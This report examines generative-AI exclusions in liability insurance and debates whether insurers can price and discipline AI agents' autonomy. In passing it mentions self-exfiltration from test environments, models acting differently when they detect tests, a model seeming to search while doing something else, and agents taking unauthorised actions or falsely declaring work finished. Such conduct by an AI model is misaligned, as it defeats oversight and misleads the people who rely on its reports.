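It is much harder to tell how many companies have lost cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. These are records of filings, and one insurer can account for many of them by filing the same form in many states. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) repeated the number the next month, but its title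 refers to policies rather than filings.

An insurer can file an exclusion form and never use it. AIG, for example, has permission to exclude generative AI but has said it has no current plans to do so. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In *What construction companies should know*, the large broker Gallagher describes CG 40 47 as beginning to appear on policies. But in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, Rosanes (2026) reported in September that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI. Neither insurers nor regulators appear to have published a count of the policies that carry an exclusion.

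Competition gives insurers a reason to limit their AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make a policy less attractive now that AI is part of nearly every business. The co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI liability cover, had forecast that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately. His company could gain customers from those exclusions, and nothing published since supports a figure that high.

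Insurers seem to be limiting their largest exposures first. Insuraviews found that about 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a company has used up the limit on its main policy. A company with an exclusion only on these policies might still have silent cover for the first $1 million of a claim and none above it. The exclusion would give it much more reason to prevent a disastrous mistake but little more reason to prevent small ones.

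### One agent's losses under the forms

Suppose the online shop also sells goods for other merchants, and lets its agent answer safety questions, post product notices and issue refunds. After a faulty update, the agent tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe, and the customer's house burns down. It also posts a notice falsely accusing a supplier of selling counterfeits, and wrongly refunds $400,000, of which $250,000 belongs to the merchants and $150,000 to the shop.

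| Loss | Policy most likely to pay | With CG 40 47 | With CG 40 48 | With Berkley's wording on the errors and omissions policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | General liability | Removed if the fire arose out of AI | Still covered | No change |
| False notice | General liability | Removed | Removed | No change |
| Merchants' $250,000 | Errors and omissions | No change | No change | Removed |
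| Shop's own $150,000 | Perhaps cyber, but doubtful | No change | No change | No change |

If the shop insured its products separately, CG 35 08 could remove that policy's coverage of the fire claim. The ISO forms do not affect the refunds, because general liability insurance does not cover purely financial losses. For a company whose agent only moves money or edits records, the widely reported ISO exclusions matter less than the wording of its cyber and errors and omissions policies.

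The dispute over "arising out of" would be about what caused the fire. If the heater had faulty wiring, the shop could argue that the fire arose out of the wiring, and the insurer could reply that the customer would have unplugged the heater without the agent's answer. Rosanes writes that under the ISO wording, a claim needs only a connection to AI to be excluded, however small the part of the work that AI touched. Trades Coverage's head of research gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job and later faces a claim to which that estimate contributed.

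ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* notes that courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and that an insurer may have to defend a lawsuit that mixes AI and non-AI allegations. If the homeowner sued over both the wiring and the advice, the insurer might have to pay for the shop's defence even if it later refused to pay for part of the damage. When McMullin spoke in July 2026, no leading case had settled how courts would read the new exclusions.

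Such disputes may be hard to avoid. Nick Studer, who runs the risk business of the broker Marsh, said that for many AI risks it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of a loss (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh arranges insurance for companies and would rather keep their cover broad, but the point is sound, because AI may be the cause of a loss, a tool that someone used or just part of the background.

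A human reviewer might also change the outcome. If a clerk had read and approved the heater advice, the shop could argue that the fire arose out of the clerk's judgment. The argument could fail because AI drafted the advice, but it gives the shop a small reason to keep the clerk. Under wording as broad as Berkley's, any alleged use of AI is enough to exclude the claim, so the clerk would make no difference.

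CSIS objects to the word "alleged" in the exclusion because a claimant's lawyer could strip a company of its cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. That could happen, but most claimants want the defendant to have insurance that can pay them, so a lawyer who knew about the exclusion would have good reason to leave AI out where possible. The insurer could still refuse the claim once evidence emerged that AI was actually used.

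### Whether exclusions make companies more careful

An exclusion can be a sensible correction. When an insurer covers AI losses without asking about them, companies that use AI carelessly pass part of the cost to everyone else who buys the same policy. Lam argues that an insurer has to be willing to accept a risk for the premium it collects, and that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". Kenneally also thinks an exclusion can be a rational decision.

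An exclusion can also make a safety check worth paying for. Suppose a review of the agent's safety advice costs the shop $4,000 a year and prevents $10,000 in expected injury claims. If silent cover would have paid $8,000 of those claims, the review saves the shop only $2,000, and a shop that considered only cost would skip it. With an exclusion, the review saves the shop the full $10,000. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects this kind of pressure to produce clearer safety standards. She points to industry advisers who were already telling companies to prepare for exclusions by keeping people in control of high-impact decisions.

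An exclusion encourages care by making the company bear the loss, not by changing its premium. An insurer that never charged for AI risk has no reason to lower the premium when it excludes that risk. A shop whose staff check all safety advice gets the same clause at the same price as a shop whose agent answers alone. The careful shop should still have fewer losses, but it can't insure the remaining ones under its ordinary policy. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $2 million fire claim, its expected annual loss is $2,000, and it might be willing to pay $3,000 for insurance. With the exclusion, the surest way to avoid the risk is to stop the agent giving safety advice at all.

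An insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to test a company's AI agent or ask what the agent is allowed to do. The company has to judge the risk alone, and it may not know the full extent of that risk, because staff can use AI tools without telling their managers.

An exclusion also doesn't always leave the loss with whoever created the risk. If the shop has only $300,000 in assets, it can't pay a $2 million claim, and the family whose house burned down bears most of the loss. The shop therefore has no more reason to be careful than if the claim were for $300,000.

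CSIS accepts that insurers are acting rationally but thinks the combined effect of their decisions could be severe. It argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. In 2012 the United States and its allies kept most tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require. CSIS says that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, and that these exclusions may soon affect AI in a similar way.

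CSIS credits insurers with helping to make buildings, cars and workplaces safer by offering cover on conditions, such as compliance with a fire code. With AI, it says, most insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", so they do not reward companies for improving their controls. CSIS wants regulators to agree how broad exclusions may be, and insurers to gather better evidence about how their customers use AI. One of the report's main proposals, a system of licensed private organisations that would verify AI systems, was developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the research.

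There is little evidence so far that these exclusions have halted AI adoption. In a 2026 survey by ServiceTitan, a software company, 38% of building contractors said AI had a measurable effect on their business, up from 17% in 2025. Insurers filed thousands of exclusions over roughly the same period, many of them for policies that contractors buy. But few contractors could have had a claim refused by then, so the survey does not show how they would react to losing cover.

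The tanker comparison also requires someone to demand proof of coverage, as ports do. Large customers often ask suppliers for proof of insurance, but a certificate of general liability insurance may satisfy them even if the policy excludes AI. This is most likely to change in construction. Gallagher warns that the CG 40 47 exclusion could affect whether a construction company meets its contract requirements or qualifies to bid, though Gallagher is a broker and earns money by helping companies fill such gaps in coverage.

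The strongest reply to CSIS is that separate AI insurance will replace the cover that insurers remove. Abraham and Sharkey expect it to grow as cyber insurance did, and think fears about insurability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". CSIS answers that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, which is too slow for AI. Rosanes reports that companies could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber risks, but that contractors cannot yet buy replacement AI cover from an admitted insurer (one licensed by their state). The gap may be closing, since Leung and colleagues list AI liability cover for small businesses that HSB, part of Munich Re, launched in March 2026.

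Exclusions can make companies more careful with AI, or deter them from adopting it, only if the companies know about them. Kenneally says that many have lost cover "unbeknownst to them", often without notice. She sells a remedy and gives no figure, but her claim is plausible because the exclusion may appear at renewal only as a form number in a list of endorsements, while the premium hardly changes. Big "I" advises insurance agents to compare each form and its edition date with last year's policy, which suggests that customers don't usually do this themselves.

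A shop that has overlooked the exclusion clause skips the $4,000 review because it believes it is insured. It has lost its coverage but is no more careful, since it learns of the exclusion only when the insurer refuses a claim, too late to prevent the loss.

CSIS proposes a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or does not mention it, which would be an easy partial fix. Lloyd's required something similar for cyber risk, in stages from January 2020. Clear statements would help buyers notice lost coverage and might lead some to ask for affirmative AI cover, but would not by themselves reward careful buyers.

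A conditional exclusion could do that. Insuraviews' presenters expect some insurers' AI exclusions to be blanket, and others to restore cover for AI use that the customer has disclosed and can have audited. An insurer that required only disclosure would treat the two shops the same, since both could truthfully report what their agents do. But an insurer could also restore cover only for safety advice that a qualified person had approved. A shop that removed the reviewer would then lose its cover for fires like the one above, and would have to weigh that loss against the wages it saved.

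## Two views of what insurers can do, and where they part

If an insurer restored cover only for safety advice that a person had approved, it would be setting a rule for the shop's conduct, much as a government regulator might. Legal scholars have argued for about twenty years over how often insurers do this, and whether it leaves customers more careful than they would be without insurance. The dispute over AI agents continues that argument, and involves some of the same people.

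### The case for insurers as private regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue set out the favourable view in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They think insurance can make customers more careful despite moral hazard, because insurers have their own reasons to prevent losses and often know more about prevention than their customers or the government.

Competition gives insurers one reason to help customers prevent losses. Suppose a safeguard costs a customer $1,000 a year and prevents $5,000 in claims. An insurer that requires it can cut the premium by $3,000, which leaves both the customer and the insurer $2,000 better off and may win business from rivals. The other reason is that once an insurer has collected the premium, it saves money on any covered loss the customer avoids.

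By pricing risk through discounts, insurers also let each company decide whether to adopt a safeguard, whereas a government agency usually has to require it of everyone or no one. Offered an accurate discount, the online shop would have a clerk check large refunds. A company that needed a $20,000 specialist to cut its losses by the same $13,500 would rightly turn the discount down.

Insurers also give advice. A customer knows which precautions it has taken but seldom knows how much each one reduces its losses. Product liability insurers therefore review designs and warnings, and pollution insurers send engineers to landfills. Some safeguards help other people too. A hidden tracking device in one car deters thieves from stealing other cars, and car insurers often give 20% off for installing one because they insure many of the cars that benefit. An insurer with many customers using the same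 AI agent would have a similar interest in learning of a new way to trick it.

The last tool is refusing to pay. Checking every application is expensive, so insurers often accept the answers and investigate only the customers who later make a claim. If the shop wrote that a clerk approves all refunds over $500, and no clerk did, the insurer could cancel the policy and reject the claim. This could be a cheap way to police autonomy. But a shop that answered truthfully in January and dropped the clerk in March hasn't misrepresented anything, so the insurer may have no grounds to refuse its claim unless the policy also requires it to keep the clerk or report the change.

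### AIUC's version of the argument

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist apply this reasoning to AI. They credit insurers with helping to make houses, electrical goods and cars safer, and expect government rules on AI to be either too broad or soon out of date. They argue that insurers profit both when companies adopt AI, because that creates new customers, and when companies keep their losses down.

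Their main mechanism works through sales. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers from copyright claims over its AI tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others were making similar promises. Smaller vendors bought insurance so that they could offer something comparable. A vendor then needs insurance to win large customers, and insurers require safeguards before they will cover it.

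*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, gives a formula for the vendor's choice. A safety commitment pays for itself only if it raises the share of prospective customers who buy by more than B/ACV, where B is the commitment's expected cost per customer and ACV is the average contract value. If the commitment costs $1,000 per customer and the average contract is worth $50,000, the vendor needs to win more than two additional customers for every hundred it approaches. Because the incentive comes from what buyers want, it gives a vendor a reason to protect its customers but does much less for someone like Wolf River Electric, which had not bought the system that defamed it.

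The three concede that insurers cannot reward good behaviour until someone can accurately model the risks of the most advanced AI systems. AIUC, which Dattani and Kvist founded, is one of the companies trying to build such models, and it would earn more if customers, insurers and legislators accepted the argument. Trout was a consultant there when they wrote the essay and later became a research fellow. He finished the research for his main academic article before joining. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported that research, and AIUC did not fund it. He received comments on the article from Dattani and from Daniel Schwarcz, one of the leading sceptics. The sceptics quoted below are academics who disclose no comparable interest.

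### Trout's model of the net effect

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to explain why insurers have reduced harm in some industries but not in others. He starts from the efficient level of care, where another dollar spent on precautions would prevent exactly one dollar of harm. Most companies miss that level even without insurance, because of what Trout calls distortions. Insurance then reduces their care further through moral hazard, and the insurer pushes it back up with deductibles, individual pricing, monitoring and conditions. The net effect is the difference between the care a company takes with insurance and the care it took without it.

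Trout gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose efficient spending on safeguards is $100,000 a year, and insurance alone would cut any company's spending by $40,000.

| Case | Spending without insurance | Insured, if the insurer does nothing | Insured, after the insurer's efforts | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted incentives, diligent insurer | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | +$20,000 |
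| Distorted incentives, lax insurer | $60,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 | −$15,000 |
| Undistorted incentives, diligent insurer | $100,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

The lax insurer gets its customer to spend an extra $25,000, but the customer is still less careful than it was before it bought the policy. The insurer's requirements alone therefore don't show whether insurance made the customer more careful. A company that already took efficient care has no room to improve, so the potential gain depends on how far companies fall short of efficient care without insurance.

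Several of Trout's distortions apply to companies that use AI agents. One is being "judgment-proof", or having too few assets to pay for the harm one could cause, like the shop with $300,000 facing a $2 million claim. A premium makes such a shop pay something for the whole risk every year, but a shop that could go bankrupt instead has little reason to buy the policy unless someone requires it. Another is optimism, since people and young companies tend to neglect unlikely disasters. Managers also change jobs every few years, so the person who removes a safeguard has often left by the time it would have mattered. A premium makes the company pay toward that distant loss this year.

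Trout then sorts accidents by victim and by size. When the victims are customers, the market already gives companies some reason to be careful, because customers who can judge a product stop buying a dangerous one and sellers want to protect their reputation. Strangers can't put the same pressure on a company because they don't buy from it. Companies are most likely to be too optimistic about rare and very large accidents, which Trout takes to mean losses above $100 million, and least likely to be able to pay for them. He thinks insurers should handle these risks better, partly because regulators make them prepare for bad years. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive the next year with 99.5% confidence.

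Trout concludes that insurers can do the most good on catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. His example is an AI model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The escapes from test environments that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 were milder cases.

Trout's conclusion is awkward for AIUC's insurance, because wrong refunds and wrong answers are mostly small accidents that hurt the deployer or its customers, which is where he expects insurers to add least. He does see a role for insurers when buyers can't tell whether a product is safe, as is often the case, because an outside body with money at stake can certify it more credibly than the seller can. AIUC-1 offers that kind of certification to customers who buy certified agents. People in the industry also told Trout that insurers give disproportionate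 attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million, twice the highest limit advertised for AIUC's cover. AIUC requires tests for much smaller policies, so it may be an exception.

The evidence for the model is suggestive. Trout cites studies of pollution insurance in which cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes left companies less careful, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm. He does not try to estimate the size of any effect, and he says the model needs more empirical testing.

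### The sceptics' case

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out the sceptical view in a 2022 law review article. They accept that insurers get customers to take precautions, but think these mostly restore the care that customers stopped taking because they were insured. They therefore expect most insurers to leave customers no more careful than they would be without insurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, sums up this objection as saying that insurers' efforts are "just a Band-Aid for a problem created by insurance". In a later article about whether companies will be able to buy AI insurance, Abraham and Sharkey expect the market to grow. It could grow a great deal without making anyone more careful.

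Trout reports two of Abraham and Schwarcz's more specific arguments. The first is that a deductible is the absence of insurance. A shop with a $50,000 deductible is careful about the first $50,000 because it is uninsured for that amount, so the insurer deserves no credit for that care. The second argument is about competition. Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 teaching the shop to test its agent properly. The shop is now cheaper to insure, and a rival that spent nothing can offer it a lower premium next year. An insurer that expects this will spend less on prevention than it is worth.

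Insurance may also encourage companies to do more of the risky activity. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* warns that insured users may use agents where mistakes matter more. Without a policy, the shop might never have let its agent pay out $5,000 at a time.

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cyber insurance, apply the sceptical argument to AI in two articles. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), they expect insurers to set premiums by a company's size and industry, as they say most cyber insurers do. This is enough to keep insurers solvent, but it means better safeguards won't lower customers' premiums. They allow for exceptions such as self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and may become frequent enough to predict. However, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) lists agents that place unwanted orders or transfer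 funds incorrectly among the risks that insurers will struggle with. Schwarcz and Wolff see four obstacles.

Data on losses is scarce, because companies rarely have to report AI failures and prefer not to. The public record is therefore mostly failures that companies couldn't hide, which may not be representative of the rest. Even an insurer that hears about an incident may not learn what part AI played in it. AI systems also change so quickly that last year's losses may not predict next year's.

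Assessing a company is also hard, because it takes technical specialists whom most insurers do not employ, and because customers and brokers prefer insurers that ask fewer questions. So insurers rely on questionnaires, which miss how a safeguard works in practice. A shop can truthfully answer that a person approves every large refund even if that person approves 400 an hour.

Insurers also don't know which safeguards to ask for. Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. But they also cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of surveyed companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies lacked access controls for their AI systems. This doesn't by itself show that missing controls lead to breaches, since many companies without a breach may have lacked them too, but access controls are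 an obvious thing for an underwriter to ask about first.

The fourth obstacle is catastrophic risk. Most companies rely on the same few AI models, so one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Insurers respond by capping or excluding such losses, and companies that aren't covered for the worst cases may ignore them.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to limit their customers' liability without reducing the harm agents cause. After an agent's mistake, the insurer might put a lawyer in charge of the investigation so that people suing the company can't obtain the findings. The company's legal costs would fall, but its engineers might never learn what went wrong. Insurers might also require safeguards that help in court but prevent few mistakes.

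Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, go further. They accept that each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers become safer. But insurers as a group depend on risk to stay in business, and Avraham and Porat claim they act to preserve it and sometimes to increase it. Trout counts Abraham and Schwarcz among the scholars who dispute this. Insurers' rush to exclude AI from coverage also fits the theory badly, since it shows that they don't welcome every new risk, particularly one they can't price.

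### How each side answers the other

Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that every new risk lacks historical data, and that AI is easier to study than most. Testers can attack a working AI system as often as they like, whereas no one can cheaply test what makes a nuclear power plant fail. Insurers already know what a copyright lawsuit costs. Trout reports that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some controls that all customers should have. He accepts that AI changes quickly enough to make pricing hard, but adds that a government agency would have the same problem. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that regulation will be difficult.

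Schwarcz and Wolff published both articles before Trout's, but they answer part of this reply. They point out that a required control is useful only if the customer maintains it, and give the example of a company that turns on multi-factor authentication but forgets some older accounts. Continuous scanning would catch some of these lapses. It is less suited to checking whether a clerk reads a refund request before approving it. Tests like AIUC's come closer, because they measure what the agent does when someone tries to misuse it.

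Trout replies that crude pricing can still do some good. A premium based only on a company's size and industry still rises as the company grows and does more, so it discourages excessive activity, though not carelessness. That is plausible for AI developers, whose revenue comes from people using their AI. The argument works poorly for the online shop, whose revenue comes from selling heaters and doesn't depend on how many refunds its agent issues on its own. For deployers, crude pricing would limit the use of agents only if premiums depended on something the agents do, such as the number or value of payments they make.

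Trout thinks Abraham and Schwarcz have a point about deductibles but calls their description misleading, because even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size suggests. The disagreement matters little for ordinary agent errors, since a loss of a few thousand dollars falls within a $50,000 deductible, so the shop pays for it either way.

Trout agrees that rivals can benefit from an insurer's spending on safety, but he thinks this is less of a problem where one insurer dominates the market or where customers own the insurer, as in a mutual. A mutual's owners receive the savings and can put pressure on careless members. Even sceptics accept that insurers specialising in one field can reduce losses. AIUC specialises, but its customers do not own it and other companies carry the risk. Trout's proposed mandate would apply only to a few leading AI developers, so it would not create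 a mutual for the online shop.

### What both sides want

Both sides think insurance needs help from government, and both favour making companies disclose more. Schwarcz and Wolff praise California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, which requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. Trout calls it a step in the right direction. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require reports of AI harms, as well as early audits and tests, and Trout says that sharing standardised incident data will be critical. Reports would help regulators even if insurers used them poorly. The California law covers large AI companies, but most of the agent mistakes in this market happen at the companies that use their products.

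The two views differ on liability. Trout wants AI developers to pay for certain catastrophes even if no one proves they were careless, because insurers would then gain less from lawyers and more from prevention. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that more liability would improve safety much, since insurers would take on most of it. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that can't be made to pay for a harm has no reason to insure against it.

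Encouraging disclosure can conflict with holding companies liable. Eastland (2026) reported in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that officials from President Trump's AI task force recommended in November 2026 that federal agencies ease liability so that companies would disclose more. More disclosure would give insurers better data for setting prices, but a company that faced less liability for the incidents it reported would have less reason to buy insurance or accept an insurer's conditions.

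### The four points on which they part

The first disagreement is about measurement. AIUC believes that tests and audits can distinguish safe agents from dangerous ones well enough to set different prices for them, while Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to price by revenue and industry instead. The current situation favours Schwarcz and Wolff. CSIS cites a 2025 Geneva Association assessment in which generative AI failed three of the nine criteria that insurers commonly use to judge whether a risk is insurable, and strained five more. CSIS thinks the most basic failure is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist. The best evidence for AIUC's view would be two quotes for the same company, with a lower price if a person approves large payments.

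Even an accurate premium can influence an agent's permissions only if it reaches whoever sets them. Ben-Shahar and Logue assume that customers will learn from premium changes which safety investments pay off, and Trout expects a premium to make managers notice risks they would otherwise ignore. Both treat the company more or less as one decision-maker. But the finance department may pay the premium while an operations manager decides what the agent can do, and the vendor may hold the policy for an agent that its customer configures. Schwarcz and Wolff are more pessimistic because they doubt that the premium will contain a useful signal at all.

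The two sides also interpret the record of earlier insurance differently. AIUC emphasises fire and motor insurance, while Schwarcz and Wolff emphasise cyber insurance. They also disagree about what counts as success in cyber insurance. Riedenstein credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, and Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable. But an insurer can profit by charging enough and excluding the worst losses, whether or not its customers become safer. To tell whether insurance made them safer, one would need to know how they would have behaved without it.

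The two views differ most on extreme losses. Trout sees these as the greatest opportunity, because an insurer that could lose billions would study the risk closely and insist on strong safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff see them as a reason for insurers to cap or exclude cover. Both could be right, since Trout also expects insurers to exclude AI catastrophes if governments leave them to choose. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can get insurers to cover these losses, and whether the insurers' caution would then reach the companies that deploy agents.

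## Whether insurers can measure and price autonomy

To quote a company one price with a person approving large payments and another without, an insurer needs a way to turn facts about an agent into dollars. Trout and colleagues suggest a formula, which they call schematic:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

They put no numbers to the terms, so the formula shows where an agent's autonomy could affect the price but not by how much.

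### The terms of the formula

The expected loss is severity times probability times exposure. Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident each time the company uses the agent, and exposure is how much the company uses it.

To estimate severity, an insurer can look at past incidents and the cost of similar human mistakes. A chatbot that copies protected text, for example, creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does it. Trout and colleagues also want adversarial tests of how large a loss could get. They argue that if determined testers can't get the agent to send an unauthorised payment, the insurer has less reason to worry about very large claims. Passing such a test gives less assurance than a hard limit, because the next attacker may know a trick the testers didn't. A $500 cap in the payment software, by contrast, limits the loss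 from each refund whatever the agent does.

Probability is harder to estimate. An insurer would normally count several years of claims, but few claims for agents exist. Trout and colleagues suggest performance tests instead, in which the agent works through realistic tasks with nobody attacking it and the insurer records how often and how it fails. Tests measure one particular system with its own safeguards, whereas an average of the industry's claims would treat two shops that use the same model alike. Tests also measure the current version of the agent, while claims describe versions that the company may have replaced.

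Insurers usually estimate exposure from revenue or company size. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure AI use directly, for example by counting the requests a company sends to the model, much as some car insurers record how their customers drive.

The remaining terms adjust the expected loss. System specification covers features that probably affect risk in ways that are hard to calculate, such as whether the agent acts or only recommends. The sector term is included because a mistake in financial services can bring fines and lawsuits that the same mistake in stock control would not. The accumulation loading charges for the chance that one fault produces claims from many customers at once. Dividing by one minus the profit margin leaves the insurer that share of each premium dollar as profit.

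Autonomy can therefore affect the price in several places. A person who approves payments lowers the probability of a wrong one, a transaction cap lowers the severity, and an agent that handles fewer payments alone has less exposure. The insurer might also give a discount for human oversight under system specification. If it had already tested the agent with the approver in place, though, that discount would count the same person twice.

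### An illustrative price for human approval

Suppose, for illustration, that the online shop's agent handles 100,000 refunds a year. Most of its errors are too small to claim for, but occasionally it makes one that costs the insurer $20,000, such as refunding a bulk order to a fraudster. Such an error happens once in 50,000 refunds if the agent works alone, and once in 200,000 if a person approves the riskiest refunds. The insurer uses an accumulation loading of 1.2 and a margin of 30%, and makes no adjustment for sector or system specification.

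| | Agent pays alone | Person approves risky refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Claimable errors a year | 2 | 0.5 |
| Expected claims | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| After the accumulation loading | $48,000 | $12,000 |
| Premium | $68,600 | $17,100 |

Approval saves the shop about $51,400 in premium. If a clerk has to approve 5% of refunds to get that saving, at $4 each, the cost is $20,000 and the shop still saves about $31,400. If the clerk has to approve 20%, the cost is $80,000 and the shop would rather pay the higher premium. So the premium leads the shop to keep a person involved only if someone can identify the risky refunds, perhaps by their size or because the money is going to a new account. A clerk who checked a random 5% would catch about 5% of the errors at best and save the shop roughly $3,400.

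The loading and the margin make the shop a little more careful than the expected claims alone would. Approving 10% of refunds would cost $40,000, more than the $30,000 in claims it prevents but less than the premium it saves.

The saving disappears if the insurer bases premiums only on revenue. Two shops with the same sales, one with the clerk and one without, would each pay the average, about $42,900, and the shop with the clerk would get no discount for the $20,000 it spends on approvals.

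Partial discounts may not be enough either. The shop needs at least 29% off the $68,600 premium to cover the $20,000 the clerk costs. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on their engineers' safety reports. With a 25% discount, the shop would still be slightly better off without the clerk, while a 40% discount would make the clerk worth keeping.

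### How many tests the insurer would need

The example assumes that the insurer knows both error rates. To be 95% confident from testing that an agent fails less than once in 50,000 refunds, the insurer would have to run about 150,000 tests without a failure. For one in 200,000, it would need about 600,000. ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests would hardly have helped, even if all of them had looked for this one kind of failure. An agent that fails once in 50,000 refunds would have an 89% chance of passing them all, and an agent four times as reliable would have a 97% chance.

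The clerk's contribution is much easier to measure. The insurer could plant 200 wrong refunds among those the clerk sees and count how many the clerk rejects. If the clerk stops 150, approval removes about three quarters of the errors it covers, give or take six percentage points. That would justify a lower premium for the supervised agent, and the test would expose a clerk who approves everything without reading. But the insurer would need the agent's own error rate to put the discount in dollars. If the agent failed only once in 500,000 refunds, the full premium would be about $6,900, and no discount could pay for the clerk.

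Tests can also miss whole types of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when a developer has tested enough. After each test, the method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next task will produce a type of failure not yet seen, and the developer can stop once the bound is low enough. The paper applies the method to about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge identified 538 types of failure. The chance of a new type began at around 15%, and the method needed about 3,000 sessions to certify that it had fallen below 10%. A version that relied mostly on cheap AI labels cut the number of sessions needing a reliable check to about 900, but needed almost 9,000 sessions in total.

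An insurer would find a bound of 10% more useful if it also knew what the unseen failures would cost. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can reveal this. If a failure too rare to detect can cause unlimited harm, its expected cost has no upper bound. A policy limit caps what the insurer pays, but the company or the people it has harmed bear the rest of the loss.

### Whether test results predict losses

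Insurers have few claims to check their tests against, so the best evidence comes from AI developers, who can compare forecasts with what their models did after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes such a comparison for several models in the GPT-5 series. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared how often the model misbehaved in these replies with how often it did so after release.

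OpenAI's older tests used prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, those tests correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The simulation was right 92% of the time on the same kinds of misbehaviour. This supports treating severity and frequency separately, as Trout and colleagues do, because adversarial tests may show how bad a failure could be but are a poor guide to how often it will happen.

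Even the better method would give an insurer estimates with large errors. Its forecasts usually came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The behavior in question was using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, and the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2. The two agents in the refund example differ by a factor of four, so an error of ordinary size could be as large as the difference between them. If the insurer underestimated the unsupervised agent's error rate by a factor of five, it would charge $68,600 instead of about $343,000. An error that affected both estimates equally would do less harm, because the careful shop would still pay a quarter of the other shop's price.

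Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. Overall it did about as well as the simulation, which was more accurate mainly where rates had changed a lot. This suggests that last year's record is a reasonable starting point for insurers when little has changed. It may be less useful when a company changes an agent's permissions, because the company does so to have the agent do something new.

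Models can often tell a test from real use. When asked, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an insurer relying on those tests will set the premium too low. A test of an agent also has to imitate the systems the agent works with. The team had one model invent the responses that another model's tools would have returned. A third model, asked which of two sessions was real, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. But the simulator could consult the original session, the company's code and a database of past tool responses. An outside insurer would need similar material from the customer.

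Misbehaviour in a chat doesn't necessarily lead to an insured loss, and neither does a failed task. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tests agents on 20 realistic jobs like those engineers do to keep online services running. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 65% of the time. Common failures included making repairs that did not last, declaring the job finished too early, and taking unauthorised actions. The first two might take an engineer an hour to fix, while an unauthorised action could delete a customer's data, but all three count equally in a pass rate.

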